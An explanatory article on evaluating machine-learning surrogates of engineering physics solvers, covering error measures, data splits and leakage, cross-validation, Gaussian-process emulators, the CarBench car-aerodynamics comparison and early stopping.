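# Testing learned engineering models against physics solvers: held-out error, overfitting, and failure on new shapes and loads

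## Learned engineering models and the solvers they are tested against

Before building a car body, a wing or a steel bracket, engineers usually compute how air will flow around it or how it will deform under load. They use a solver, a program that approximately solves the governing physical equations. Solvers for fluids are called computational fluid dynamics (CFD) codes, and most solvers for solid parts use the finite-element method. A detailed simulation can take hours, and a design team may want to compare hundreds of shapes.

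A surrogate is a machine-learning model that engineers train on the results of past simulations to predict the result for a new design in seconds or less. It reproduces regularities in its training cases rather than solving the equations, and it returns an answer even for a design unlike any of them. Engineers therefore test a surrogate by comparing its predictions with the solver's on cases left out of training. Researchers agree much less on which cases to use. Some accept new designs from the same range as the training designs, while others hold back whole families of shapes. Others want a check on each prediction, or want the solver to confirm any result that an engineer means to act on.

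### From a shape to a force

*Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified race-car front wing running close to the ground. The simulation starts with a computer-aided design drawing, in which five measurements, including sweep and angle of attack, and a choice among 27 cross-sections define the wing's shape. The surface must be watertight because the next step fills the surrounding air with a grid of small cells, called a mesh, and a gap would leave it unclear which side of the surface is air. Meshes of several million cells are common. In the finite-volume method, which is standard in CFD, the solver balances the mass and momentum entering and leaving each cell and stores one value of pressure and velocity per cell.

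The solver also needs boundary conditions, which prescribe what happens at the edges of the domain: how fast air enters, what the pressure is where it leaves, whether a wall holds the air next to it still. They matter as much as the shape does. Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *AeroZoo*, a collection of 3,815 solved flow problems, placed one car in several enclosures at the same inlet speed. Solid tunnel walls raised its drag by 13%. A second inlet on a neighbouring side of the box raised the force coefficient along the main flow from 0.026 to 0.55. (A force coefficient is a force divided by a reference pressure and an area, so that engineers can compare bodies of different size and speed.)

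With shape, mesh and boundary conditions in place, the solver adjusts the values in the cells until the equations balance to within a tolerance. The result is a field, a quantity with a value at every point. Engineers often want a single number out of it, and they get one by adding up the field over the surface:

force = Σ Aⱼ (pⱼ nⱼ + tⱼ)

Here Aⱼ is the area of one small surface patch, pⱼ the pressure on it, nⱼ the direction from the air into the body, and tⱼ the friction per unit area that the air exerts. Drag is the part of this force along the flow and lift is the part at right angles to the ground, and both are integrated quantities.

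Solid mechanics uses the same approach. In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) modeled a flat steel plate, 60 inches by 10, usually with one or more holes in it. They fixed the left edge, pulled on the right edge, and divided the plate into triangles. The finite-element code then computed the von Mises stress at each corner of every triangle. Von Mises stress combines the stresses acting in different directions into a single number, which engineers compare with the stress at which the metal starts to yield. Adding up the stresses along the fixed edge would again give an integrated quantity, the total force on the support.

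### From solved cases to a surrogate

A simulation takes a shape, boundary conditions and a material, and computes a field. A surrogate is a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes the same inputs and predicts the field. During training, a program gives the surrogate the inputs of a solved case, measures how far its prediction is from the solver's field, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over all the training cases.

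The number of solved cases is small by machine learning standards. Kunz and Choudhary combined 11 plates with 20 loads for 220 simulations, and went through them 10,000 times in training. Cenzato and colleagues ran 770 simulations of 194 wings at four heights above the ground. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger public dataset, DrivAerNet++, whose 8,150 car designs took more than three million processor hours to simulate. The most accurate surrogates in its comparison predicted the pressure at 10,000 points on a car in about 30 milliseconds.

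A surrogate can only use what its inputs contain. Sharpe and colleagues point out that if the inflow varies between cases but is not an input, identical inputs have different correct answers and no model can fit them all. Leaving out an inflow that never varies does no harm in the test, but the surrogate then works only for that inflow.

To measure how accurate the learned mapping is, researchers divide the solved cases into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, choose between versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate its error. Held-out error is the error on cases used neither to fit the model nor to choose it. Elrefaie and colleagues used 5,819 cars for training, 1,148 for validation and 1,154 for testing. They rescaled the data using an average pressure computed only from the training cars, because an average over all the cars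 would leak some information about the test set. Sharpe and colleagues set the rule "Validation is for selection only" for their own benchmark, which means that nobody may train on the validation cases or report the error on them as the final score.

A random split assigns each case to a set by chance, so the three sets resemble one another. With 194 wings at four heights each, a random split of the individual simulations would put most wings in both the training and test sets, at different heights. A family split avoids this by keeping every variant of a base shape, or every case of one kind, in a single set.

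A model overfits when it fits details of the training cases that do not recur in new ones. The usual sign is an error that is low on the training cases and much higher on others. For instance, when Sharpe and colleagues withheld the boundary conditions from two kinds of surrogate, the models memorised their training flows, and the validation error was four to six times the training error. One common remedy is early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops falling.

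Overfitting is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution failure. A case is in-distribution if it resembles the training cases, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them in shape, load, condition or solver. A model that does not overfit can still fail on out-of-distribution cases, as the spring example below shows.

### Four measures of error

Four formulas cover most of the published results. In the first three rows below, uᵢ is the solver's value at point i, ûᵢ is the surrogate's prediction there, M is the number of points and ū is the mean of the solver's values. In the last row, r and r̂ are the designs' ranks by the solver's result and by the surrogate's.

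| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Σ(ûᵢ − uᵢ)² / M | The average squared miss, which a few large misses can dominate |
| Relative L2 error | √(Σ(ûᵢ − uᵢ)²) / √(Σuᵢ²) | The size of the miss as a fraction of the size of the field; predicting zero everywhere scores 1 |
| R² | 1 − Σ(uᵢ − ûᵢ)² / Σ(uᵢ − ū)² | 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always answering the mean, and below 0 is worse than that |
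| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | cov(r, r̂) / (σ(r) · σ(r̂)) | 1 means the solver's order exactly, −1 the reverse order |

Researchers apply R² to both fields and integrated quantities, and it measures something different in each case. Kunz and Choudhary compute it over the points of a plate, so it measures how well the model reproduces the stress pattern. *AB-UPT* (2025), which introduced one of the stronger car surrogates, computes it over the drag and lift values of a set of cars, so it measures how well the model predicts the differences between cars. Rank correlation is useful when an engineer only has to pick the best of several designs. According to *Advectra* (2026), the order of candidate designs often matters as much as the absolute error, and *METRO* (2026) calls it often more critical in industrial work.

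The same predictions can look much more accurate by one measure than by another. The most accurate model in the comparison by Elrefaie and colleagues has an R² of 0.96, which sounds nearly perfect, but its relative L2 error is about 14%. This is partly because R² uses squared errors, and 14% squared is about 2%.

R² also depends on how much the solver's values vary. On the plate without a hole, the surrogate of Kunz and Choudhary scored an R² of about −0.01 at the lightest test load. They attribute this to how rare such stress patterns are in the training data. The formula probably contributes too, because the stress in a plain plate is almost uniform, so the denominator in R² is close to zero and even a small error lowers the score sharply.

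### A worked example: the stiffening spring

Suppose that a spring gets stiffer as it stretches, with force F = x + 0.1x³ at stretch x. Suppose also that an engineer does not know this formula, has solver results only for x between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line to them. The least-squares line is

F = −0.02 + 1.09x

This line is very accurate on new points between 0 and 1, with an R² of about 0.999 and a relative L2 error of about 2%. Its largest error there is 0.03, at x = 1, where the true force is 1.1. At x = 3, however, the line predicts 3.25 and the true force is 5.7, an error of 43%.

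The cubic term explains both results. At x = 1 it supplies only 0.1 of the 1.1 units of force, and the line can match most of that by increasing its slope from 1 to 1.09. At x = 3 the cubic term supplies 2.7 of the 5.7 units, which is too much for a small change in slope to match.

The line is not overfitted. It has two adjustable numbers, and with plenty of points its error is the same on the training data as on new points in the same range. More data between 0 and 1 would not help, since the line is already the one that an unlimited supply of evenly spread points would produce. The held-out test correctly measured the line's error between 0 and 1, but that result does not apply at x = 3. An engineer who thought to add a cubic term would match the spring exactly, but nobody has a short list of terms to try for the flow around a car.

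The spring also shows that the measures can disagree widely. For points between x = 2 and x = 3, the line's R² is about −2.3, so it predicts worse than the mean force in that range would. Yet its rank correlation is 1, because both the line and the true curve rise with x. Some authors report the squared correlation between prediction and truth and call it R². By that measure the line scores 0.996 on the same points, because correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or an error of scale.

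### Four kinds of change

In practice, a case goes out of distribution when its shape, load or boundary condition, material, or solver differs from those in training. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSHIFT*, built a benchmark around such changes in hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks, all industrial problems. They divided the range of input parameters into non-overlapping regions, trained models in one region and tested them in another. Their main examples of what causes problems for surrogates in use are material parameters and geometries absent from training.

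Kunz and Choudhary tested predictions for plates under new loads and with new holes. On nine of the eleven training plates, R² stayed above 0.97 at every new load, including one a fifth higher than any in training. For plates with new holes, also under new loads, R² ranged from 0.97 for a hexagon to below zero for a large J, with 0.71 for a triangle and 0.32 for a figure of eight. The plates are linearly elastic, so doubling the pull doubles the stress everywhere without changing its pattern. Stress doesn't scale this way in a part that behaves like the stiffening spring, so these results are not enough to conclude that new loads are generally easier to predict than new shapes.

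A change of solver differs from the other changes because it can change the "correct" answer even when the car and the air stay the same. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, trained surrogates on one collection of simulated road cars and tested them on others. One surrogate had a pressure error of 0.042 on its own collection and 1.020 on another collection of road cars. The two collections differ in their shapes, solver version, flow conditions and turbulence model (the approximation used for eddies the solver does not compute), so the comparison does not show how much of the failure comes from the solver and turbulence model.

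### Verification, validation and held-out error

Engineers distinguished between verifying and validating simulations long before surrogates came into use. Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, a tutorial page on a NASA website, describes this as "solving the equations right" and recommends comparing a code with exact or highly accurate mathematical solutions, not with experiments. Validation means checking whether the results match reality closely enough for the intended use, which the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* describes as "solving the right equations". Validation requires experiments and holds only for the range of applications they cover.

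Testing a surrogate against a solver does not measure the solver's own errors, because the test takes the solver's output as the truth. If the mesh was too coarse or the turbulence model was wrong for the flow, a perfect surrogate would reproduce the mistake and have a held-out error of zero. Elrefaie and colleagues state that their error figures measure only the surrogate's error, and that any gap between the simulations and physical reality is additional.

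The validation set of machine learning is easily confused with validation in the engineer's sense, which is unrelated. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) warn against a similar confusion with cross-validation, which estimates accuracy on data like the training data. They want a form of verification for learned models, which they write currently consists of running the trained model on separate test data. They call this insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

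Sharpe and colleagues trace a surrogate's total error to four sources: the equations differ from reality, the solver's answer differs from the exact solution of the equations, the surrogate's answer differs from the solver's on problems like its training cases, and it differs by more on unfamiliar problems. Held-out error measures only the last two, and if every test case resembles the training cases, it measures only the third.

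## The case for testing on held-out designs from the same design space

Most engineering teams need a surrogate to work only for a limited range of shapes. A team developing a car, for example, decides early on limits for the car's length, rear window slope and ride height. It runs the solver on designs within those limits, trains a surrogate on the results, and uses the surrogate to compare other designs within the same limits. *Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Architectures for Aerodynamical Predictions* (Scherz, Hines and Bekemeyer, 2026) gives shape optimisation and load analysis as typical uses, because both often need simulations for many combinations of parameters.

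For this work the surrogate only has to interpolate between solved cases. A random sample of the design space contains the kinds of design the team will ask about, in the right proportions, so the average error on that sample estimates the error in use. A test on lorries would measure performance on vehicles the team will not ask about, and could lead the team to reject a tool that is accurate for its own designs.

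Pierre Baqué runs Neural Concept, a company that sells surrogates. In *Finding the Path to Value in Engineering AI*, Baqué argues that the right way to judge a surrogate is to recreate the actual conditions of its use. Neural Concept has published good results on the public car data behind CarBench, but Baqué warns that one can never assume from such results that a model will do best in a particular setup. An advocate of random splits can agree, since the argument for them is that each company should draw test cases from its own design space.

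### What a random sample guarantees

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the quantity that a test should estimate as the expected error over the cases that will occur in use:

R = E[L(y, f(x))]

Here x is a design, y is the solver's result for it, f(x) is the surrogate's prediction and L is the chosen measure of error. Nobody can compute R exactly, because that would mean solving every possible design. The engineer instead averages the errors on n test cases:

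ē = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the test designs come from the same distribution as the designs in use, each test error has expected value R. Their average does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate of R. This holds for any physics, type of surrogate or number of design parameters, provided the test cases are truly held out.

An unbiased estimate can still differ from the true value by chance. When the test cases are independent, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the error across cases. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of ē contains R about 95% of the time.

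CarBench, by Elrefaie and colleagues, reports a relative L2 error of 0.136 for its most accurate model, with a 95% interval of ±0.0024 based on 1,154 test cars. That implies a σ of about 0.042. CarBench criticises an earlier car benchmark for testing on only 48 cars. With that few, the standard error would be √(1154/48) ≈ 4.9 times as large, and the interval would widen to about ±0.012. The second-best model in CarBench has an error of 0.146, so the two models' intervals are clearly separate with 1,154 cars but would overlap heavily with 48. An earlier evaluation on the same car dataset used ten test cars, for which the interval would be about ±0.026.

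How well a test set can rank models also depends on the measure of error. The best model's MSE is 559 ± 160, an uncertainty of 29%, while the uncertainty in its relative L2 error is 2%. Squaring gives a few bad points a lot of weight. When Elrefaie and colleagues dropped the worst 0.01% of surface points for one model, its MSE fell from 564 to 475. Even with 1,154 test cars, the MSE intervals are too wide to separate the leading models.

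### Cross-validation for small datasets

A large test set takes a lot of computing time. At the average processor time for a DrivAerNet++ simulation, CarBench's 1,154 test cars took more than 400,000 processor hours to solve, and none of them were used for training. A team with 100 solved cases can rarely set aside enough of them for a precise test.

Cross-validation uses every case for both purposes. In k-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides the cases into k equal groups, trains a model on all but one group, and measures its error on the group left out. After k rounds every case has served as a test case exactly once, and the average of all the errors is the estimate. The engineer then usually trains a final model on all the cases. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme version, with a single case in each group:

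LOO error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))²

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained on every case except case i.

The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, because each model it uses is trained on fewer cases than the final one. The effect can be large in a small, evenly spread sample. For the stiffening spring, a line fitted to solver results at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.013 over the whole range from 0 to 1, but leave-one-out gives 0.033. Most of the excess comes from the two end points. When x = 1 is left out, for example, the line has to extrapolate from 0.75, and it predicts 1.05 where the true force is 1.10. The final line doesn't have to extrapolate within this range, because its training data include both ends.

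The precision of a cross-validated error is harder to judge than that of an error measured on a separate test set. Any two of the k models share most of their training cases, so their errors are correlated. Baygin and colleagues warn that the spread between the k scores is therefore not an uncertainty interval based on independent samples.

They also say that leave-one-out estimates can vary a lot from one dataset to another. By contrast, O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that to a first approximation the variance of k-fold cross-validation does not depend on k, and that under reasonable conditions on the model leave-one-out has the smallest variance of all. They point out that each case affects the estimate through its own error and through the models it helps to train. K-fold gives every case equal weight in both roles, while repeated random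 splitting tests some cases more often than others by chance, which adds variance. Their result covers variation in the data and the splits, but not the random starting point of a neural network's training.

For neural networks, the amount of training required usually determines which test method is practical. Leave-one-out testing on the 220 plate simulations of Kunz and Choudhary would require 220 training runs of 10,000 passes each.

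### The older practice for Gaussian-process emulators

Statisticians were testing surrogates, which they call emulators or metamodels, long before neural networks became common in this work. Their standard tool is the Gaussian process, which predicts a value at each new point and a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation is small near solved cases and grows with distance from them.

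A basic Gaussian process passes exactly through its training points, so its training error is zero and can't be used to measure accuracy. *An efficient methodology for modeling complex computer codes with Gaussian processes* (2008) therefore requires either k-fold cross-validation or a separate test sample, and uses it to compute the predictivity coefficient, Q². Q² is R² computed only on predictions for cases left out of the fit.

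With only a few dozen solver runs, a random sample tends to leave gaps in some places and clusters in others, so emulator builders use space-filling samples that spread the points evenly. Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictivity assessment*, apply the same idea to the test set, because a small random one may fall too close to the training points or leave large areas untested. Placing the test points in the gaps between training points fixes both problems but overestimates the average error, since a model is usually least accurate there. They correct for this by weighting each test error individually. On an industrial case from the French electricity company EDF, they found the method an efficient alternative to cross-validation, which takes much more computation. They calculate the weights from a statistical model of how the error varies across the design space, so the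 method relies on an assumption that a plain random sample doesn't need.

*Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010) addresses how to validate an emulator with as few additional solver runs as possible.

Leave-one-out is cheap for a Gaussian process. As *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) recounts, the residuals follow directly from the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly the model expects each pair of outputs to vary together. If C is that matrix and the process has mean zero, the residual for case i divided by its predicted standard deviation is

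zᵢ = [C⁻¹y]ᵢ / √[C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

A single matrix inversion thus replaces n refits, provided that the settings of the covariance stay fixed.

These standardised residuals test the error bars as well as the predictions. If the model is right, they should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95% of them should lie between −2 and 2. If many fall outside that range, the emulator is overconfident. For example, *Dynamical modelling of dwarf-spheroidal galaxies using Gaussian-process emulation* (2018) plots the ordered residuals against the values expected from a normal distribution (a Q-Q plot), and then plots the residuals against the predicted values to look for a trend. *Inference for spatial processes using imperfect data from measurements and numerical simulations* (2016) describes the same comparison for separate validation points, following earlier work by Bastos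 and O'Hagan.

The residuals are correlated here too, and ignoring this can be misleading. In an example in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021), the model looked inadequate on the usual Q-Q plot. Once the calculation removed the correlation, the model's assumptions no longer looked unreasonable.

### CarBench: eleven models on 1,154 unseen cars

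CarBench is the largest test of this kind for cars. Elrefaie and colleagues compared eleven model configurations that predict the pressure on a car's surface from its shape. The intervals below are at the 95% level.

| Model | How it combines information across the car | Adjustable numbers (millions) | Relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | One summary of all surface points | 1.67 | 0.3803 ± 0.0020 |
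| NeuralOperator | A coarse grid, 32 cells along each side | 2.10 | 0.3016 ± 0.0019 |
| PointMAE | One summary of all surface points | 1.67 | 0.2713 ± 0.0016 |
| PointNetLarge | One summary of all surface points | 32.58 | 0.2436 ± 0.0013 |
| RegDGCNN | Links between each point and its 40 nearest neighbours | 1.44 | 0.2006 ± 0.0016 |
| PointTransformer | Links between each point and its 16 nearest neighbours | 3.05 | 0.1909 ± 0.0024 |
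| TripNet | Three flat feature maps at right angles | 7.92 | 0.1623 ± 0.0022 |
| Transolver++ | Learned groups of points from the whole surface | 1.81 | 0.1573 ± 0.0023 |
| Transolver | Learned groups of points from the whole surface | 2.47 | 0.1503 ± 0.0024 |
| TransolverLarge | Learned groups of points from the whole surface | 7.58 | 0.1457 ± 0.0025 |
| AB-UPT | Anchor points spread over the whole surface | 6.01 | 0.1358 ± 0.0024 |

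The worst model's error is 2.8 times the best model's. Model size explains little of this difference, since PointNetLarge has more than twenty times as many trainable parameters as RegDGCNN but a larger error.

Elrefaie and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets. They picked 1,154 cars at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average error. They did this 2,000 times, keeping the proportions of the three body types constant, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They picked whole cars because the errors at neighbouring points on a car's surface are closely related. Each car contributes 10,000 points, so picking points individually would treat more than 11 million related values as independent and make the intervals far too narrow.

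To compare two models, the team took the difference between their errors on each car and bootstrapped the differences. AB-UPT leads TransolverLarge by 0.0099, with an interval from 0.0082 to 0.0115, and has the smaller error on 88.6% of the cars. The interval is about ±0.0017, half the ±0.0035 or so expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Pairing narrows it because a car that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. With only 48 cars, the paired interval would be roughly ±0.008, just narrow enough to show that AB-UPT is ahead.

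Neither calculation captures the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same model start from different random numbers and end with slightly different predictions, and Elrefaie and colleagues trained each model in the main comparison only once. They measured this variation once by accident, in a side experiment where a setting meant to remove part of Transolver's input had no effect, so they trained the same configuration twice. The second run's MSE was 2.1% higher, and the paired bootstrap gave an interval from 1.3% to 2.9%, so two runs of the same model would usually be judged significantly different.

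The order at the top of the table is therefore less reliable than the intervals suggest. The AB-UPT result comes from a trained model that its developers supplied. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained AB-UPT from scratch, its error was 0.154, which would put it behind TransolverLarge and Transolver. When they trained the other models with identical settings, TransolverLarge's error rose to 0.156 and its lead over the two smaller Transolvers shrank to less than 0.001. These effects are far too small to explain the gap between these models and PointNet, at 0.38.

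### When the argument holds

The guarantee depends on the test cases resembling the cases in use, so it holds best for one product family under fixed conditions, such as the cars in CarBench. These cars are variants of eight base models, and *DrivAerNet++* (2024) describes how they combine three body types with different underbodies and wheels. *GA-Field* (2026) notes that they all face the same airflow of 30 metres per second. The random-split results therefore apply to a new variant of those base models at that speed, but not to a crosswind or a different speed. Errors were generally larger when Elrefaie and colleagues tested models on body types absent from training.

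If the team uses the surrogate for optimisation, its average error over the whole space can be lower than its error on the designs that the optimiser selects. The optimiser moves towards designs with the lowest predicted drag, and these include designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. The definition of Q² in Fekhari and colleagues partly addresses this by letting the engineer give more weight to the regions that matter most, but the engineer has to know in advance which regions those are.

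The cases also have to be independent, or at least a random selection from a larger pool. *DrivAerNet* (2024), the forerunner of DrivAerNet++, generated its cars by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every parameter into as many intervals as there are designs and uses each interval once. The designs are not independent, because this method spreads them out. A random 15% of them still represents the rest fairly, so it is a sound test set.

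Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, accepts that such surrogates succeed within these limits, and describes them as compressed interpolants of one solver over one range of parameters. Roohi's objection is to the conclusions researchers draw from random splits, and it extends to work from Roohi's own group. When the training cases form a dense sweep, neighbouring simulations are strongly correlated, so the test measures interpolation between near-duplicates. In Roohi's view, researchers learn almost nothing from this about design exploration, which is the usual reason for building the surrogate. A random split still tests the intended use when a team only wants to fill in a dense sweep, because the new cases will also be near-duplicates of the training cases.

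### Related cases on both sides of the split

The argument fails when the test cases are closer to the training cases than the designs in use will be. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. It is easy to cause by accident, because a random split assigns each row of a file separately, and several rows may come from the same design or simulation.

To avoid this, Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new when the model is in use and splitting the data by that unit. In the race-car data of Cenzato and colleagues, a random split by simulation is a correct test for a surrogate that will predict known wings at new heights, but a biased one for a surrogate that will predict new wings.

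Even when the split is correct, a test set of related cases is also less informative than the same number of independent cases. If each design contributes m cases whose errors have correlation ρ, then N cases provide about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four heights per wing and a correlation of 0.8, the 770 wing simulations would be equivalent to about 226 independent ones. Repeating the split does not help, because it adds no new wings.

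Leakage is severe when the data are snapshots of a single simulation, since each one is almost a copy of the one before. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, trained a surrogate for one step of a simulation of a collapsing star. They split the data by contiguous stretches to limit near-copies across the training and held-out sets. On the held-out stretches, the surrogate scored an R² of 0.87 to 0.94 for the changes in radiation, energy and momentum. They still call these figures optimistic, because all the data came from one run. On a separate run, R² was only 0.06 to 0.32 for energy and 0.29 to 0.45 for momentum. The separate run also used a finer grid, so leakage may not account for the whole drop.

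The effect of near-copies is easier to isolate with a fixed model, as *Refnd* (2026) does for peptides (short chains of amino acids). Under a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the true values for test peptides at least 80% identical to a training peptide. For those at most 50% identical to any training peptide, the correlation was 0.50. The first group was much larger (1,494 peptides versus 231), so the overall score mostly reflected the near-copies.

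*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault detection in bearings, keeps the model fixed and changes only the test cases. The paper explains that this is better than comparing two splits because a new split also changes the training set, so a lower score could mean either less leakage or less varied training data. Engineers could do the same for car shapes by measuring the distance from each test car to its nearest training car and reporting the error separately for near and distant cars.

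Even in a careful dataset, an earlier split may have separated related cases. *Local Consistency Does Not Guarantee Global Conservation*, a 2026 study of airway flow, grouped related geometries and kept each group on one side of the split. This required changing the labels of 40 of about 3,900 simulations of branching airways.

The relationship between training and test cases is sometimes harder to classify. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) splits its simulations at random by whole case, so no simulation has snapshots in both the training and test sets. In its wake-flow data, however, each of the 138 test cases has the same schedule of changing inflow as some training cases, at a different inflow level. The test is therefore fair for an engineer who will reuse those schedules, but likely too easy for one who will apply a new schedule.

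## Detecting overfitting, stopping training early and choosing a model on validation data

Training produces many versions of a surrogate, because each adjustment to its parameters gives a slightly different model. Engineers also try several kinds of surrogate, each with several settings. They use the validation set to decide how long to train and which version to keep. The chosen version therefore looks more accurate on that set than it really is. If the validation cases all resemble the training cases, another version may work better under new conditions.

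### Reading the training and validation curves

During training, a program measures the error on the training and validation sets at regular intervals and plots both against the number of epochs (passes through the training cases). At first both errors fall. If both level off at a high value, the surrogate is underfitting because it is too simple or lacks a necessary input. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the surrogate is overfitting, and more training makes it worse on new cases.

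A gap between training and validation error is weaker evidence of overfitting than a rising validation error. Training error is nearly always lower because training fits the model to those cases, and the gap often widens while validation error is still falling. Some gaps have causes that stopping training early cannot fix, such as the missing boundary conditions in the experiments of Sharpe and colleagues.

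Training and validation curves are also comparable only if they measure error the same way. Nasrollahi and Orak (2026), in *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling*, train surrogates to predict how a steel tower and a beam vibrate. They point out that the reported training error often comes from small random batches with dropout switched on. Dropout disables random parts of the model during training, which usually raises the training error, so the gap between training and validation error can look smaller than it is. They therefore measure both errors with the same formula, the same sampling and dropout off.

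### Early stopping as an algorithm

Early stopping has three settings: the check interval, the minimum improvement and the patience. The program then works as follows.

1. At every check, measure the validation error.
2. If it is below the saved model's validation error by at least the minimum improvement, save the current model and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop training and restore the saved model.

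The made-up run below has a check every 10 epochs, a minimum improvement of 0.001 and a patience of three checks.

| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Saved model's validation error | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.110 | 0.1350 | 0.1350 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.092 | 0.1220 | 0.1220 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.1215 | 0.1220 | 1 |
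| 60 | 0.071 | 0.1180 | 0.1180 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.064 | 0.1200 | 0.1180 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.058 | 0.1190 | 0.1180 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.053 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 3 |

Training stops at epoch 90, and the program restores the model from epoch 60. At epoch 50 the validation error falls by only 0.0005, less than the minimum improvement, so the counter rises to one. With a patience of one check, training would end there and miss the better model at epoch 60. The gap between the training and validation errors grows from 0.030 at epoch 40 to 0.047 at epoch 60, even though the model improves on new cases.

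*Early Stopping — But When?* (Lutz Prechelt, 1998) compared several criteria for stopping neural network training. One stops training when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. In the run above, the excess is 4.2% at epoch 90, so a 5% threshold would let training continue. Another divides this excess by a measure of how fast the training error is falling, and a third stops training after the validation error has risen several times in a row. On average, the slower criteria lowered the error on new cases by about 4% but took about four times as long.

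Recent work on surrogates tends to allow many epochs without improvement before stopping training. For the SIMSHIFT benchmark, Setinek and colleagues validated every 10 epochs and stopped after 500 epochs without improvement, or after 2,000 epochs in total (1,500 for heatsinks). Many teams instead train for a fixed time and keep the saved version, or checkpoint, with the lowest validation error.

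### Why stopping early limits overfitting

Least squares shows the mechanism exactly. With suitable coordinates for the model's weights, half the mean squared training error is, apart from a constant,

½ Σ λⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ*)²

Here wⱼ is one weight, wⱼ* is its value that best fits the training data, and the curvature λⱼ measures how quickly the error grows as wⱼ moves away from wⱼ*. The curvature is larger in directions where the training inputs vary more.

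Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. With step size η, the update is

wⱼ ← wⱼ − ηλⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ*)

so every step multiplies the remaining distance to wⱼ* by 1 − ηλⱼ. Starting from zero, and with ηλⱼ below 1, the weight after t steps is

wⱼ(t) = [1 − (1 − ηλⱼ)ᵗ] wⱼ*

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, after t = 50 steps, gradient descent has fitted more than 99% of a component with λ = 1 but only 5% of one with λ = 0.01.

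This helps because the training data determine the low-curvature weights poorly. If the n training outputs contain random errors with variance σ², the error in the best-fitting weight has variance σ²/(nλⱼ), which is 100 times as large for λⱼ = 0.01 as for λⱼ = 1. A solver has no measurement noise, but incomplete convergence, differences between meshes and details too fine for the surrogate to represent can have a similar effect.

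Suppose σ²/n = 0.01 and the true weights are 1 for the high-curvature component and 0.2 for the low-curvature one. If training runs to the end, each component adds 0.01 to the expected squared error on new cases of the same kind, for a total of 0.020. After 50 steps the total is 0.010, because the model has learned almost none of the noise in the low-curvature component. It has also missed most of that component's true effect, but that effect is small.

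If the true low-curvature weight were 3 instead of 0.2, stopping after 50 steps would leave an error of 0.091, more than four times the error after full training. An engineer therefore has to use the validation set rather than the formula to decide when to stop. For a neural network, the formula is only a rough guide because the curvatures change during training.

### The lowest of many scores is too low

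Suppose an engineer trains 50 surrogates that all have the same true error. Their validation scores still differ by chance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. With a true error of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the surrogate with the lowest score would have a validation error of about 8.9%, but its error on new cases would still be 10%.

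The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000. It is smaller when the candidates share a validation set, because an easy set lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which is lowest. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The paired and unpaired intervals for the two leading car models in CarBench imply a correlation of about 0.77, which would reduce the bias for 50 candidates to about 1.1 standard deviations. Checkpoints from a single run are usually more alike than two different models, so their bias should be smaller still.

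The chosen model's score on an untouched test set does not have this bias, no matter how many candidates there were. If the engineer looks at the test score, changes the model and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set. Nasrollahi and Orak similarly warn about making repeated development decisions on one validation set.

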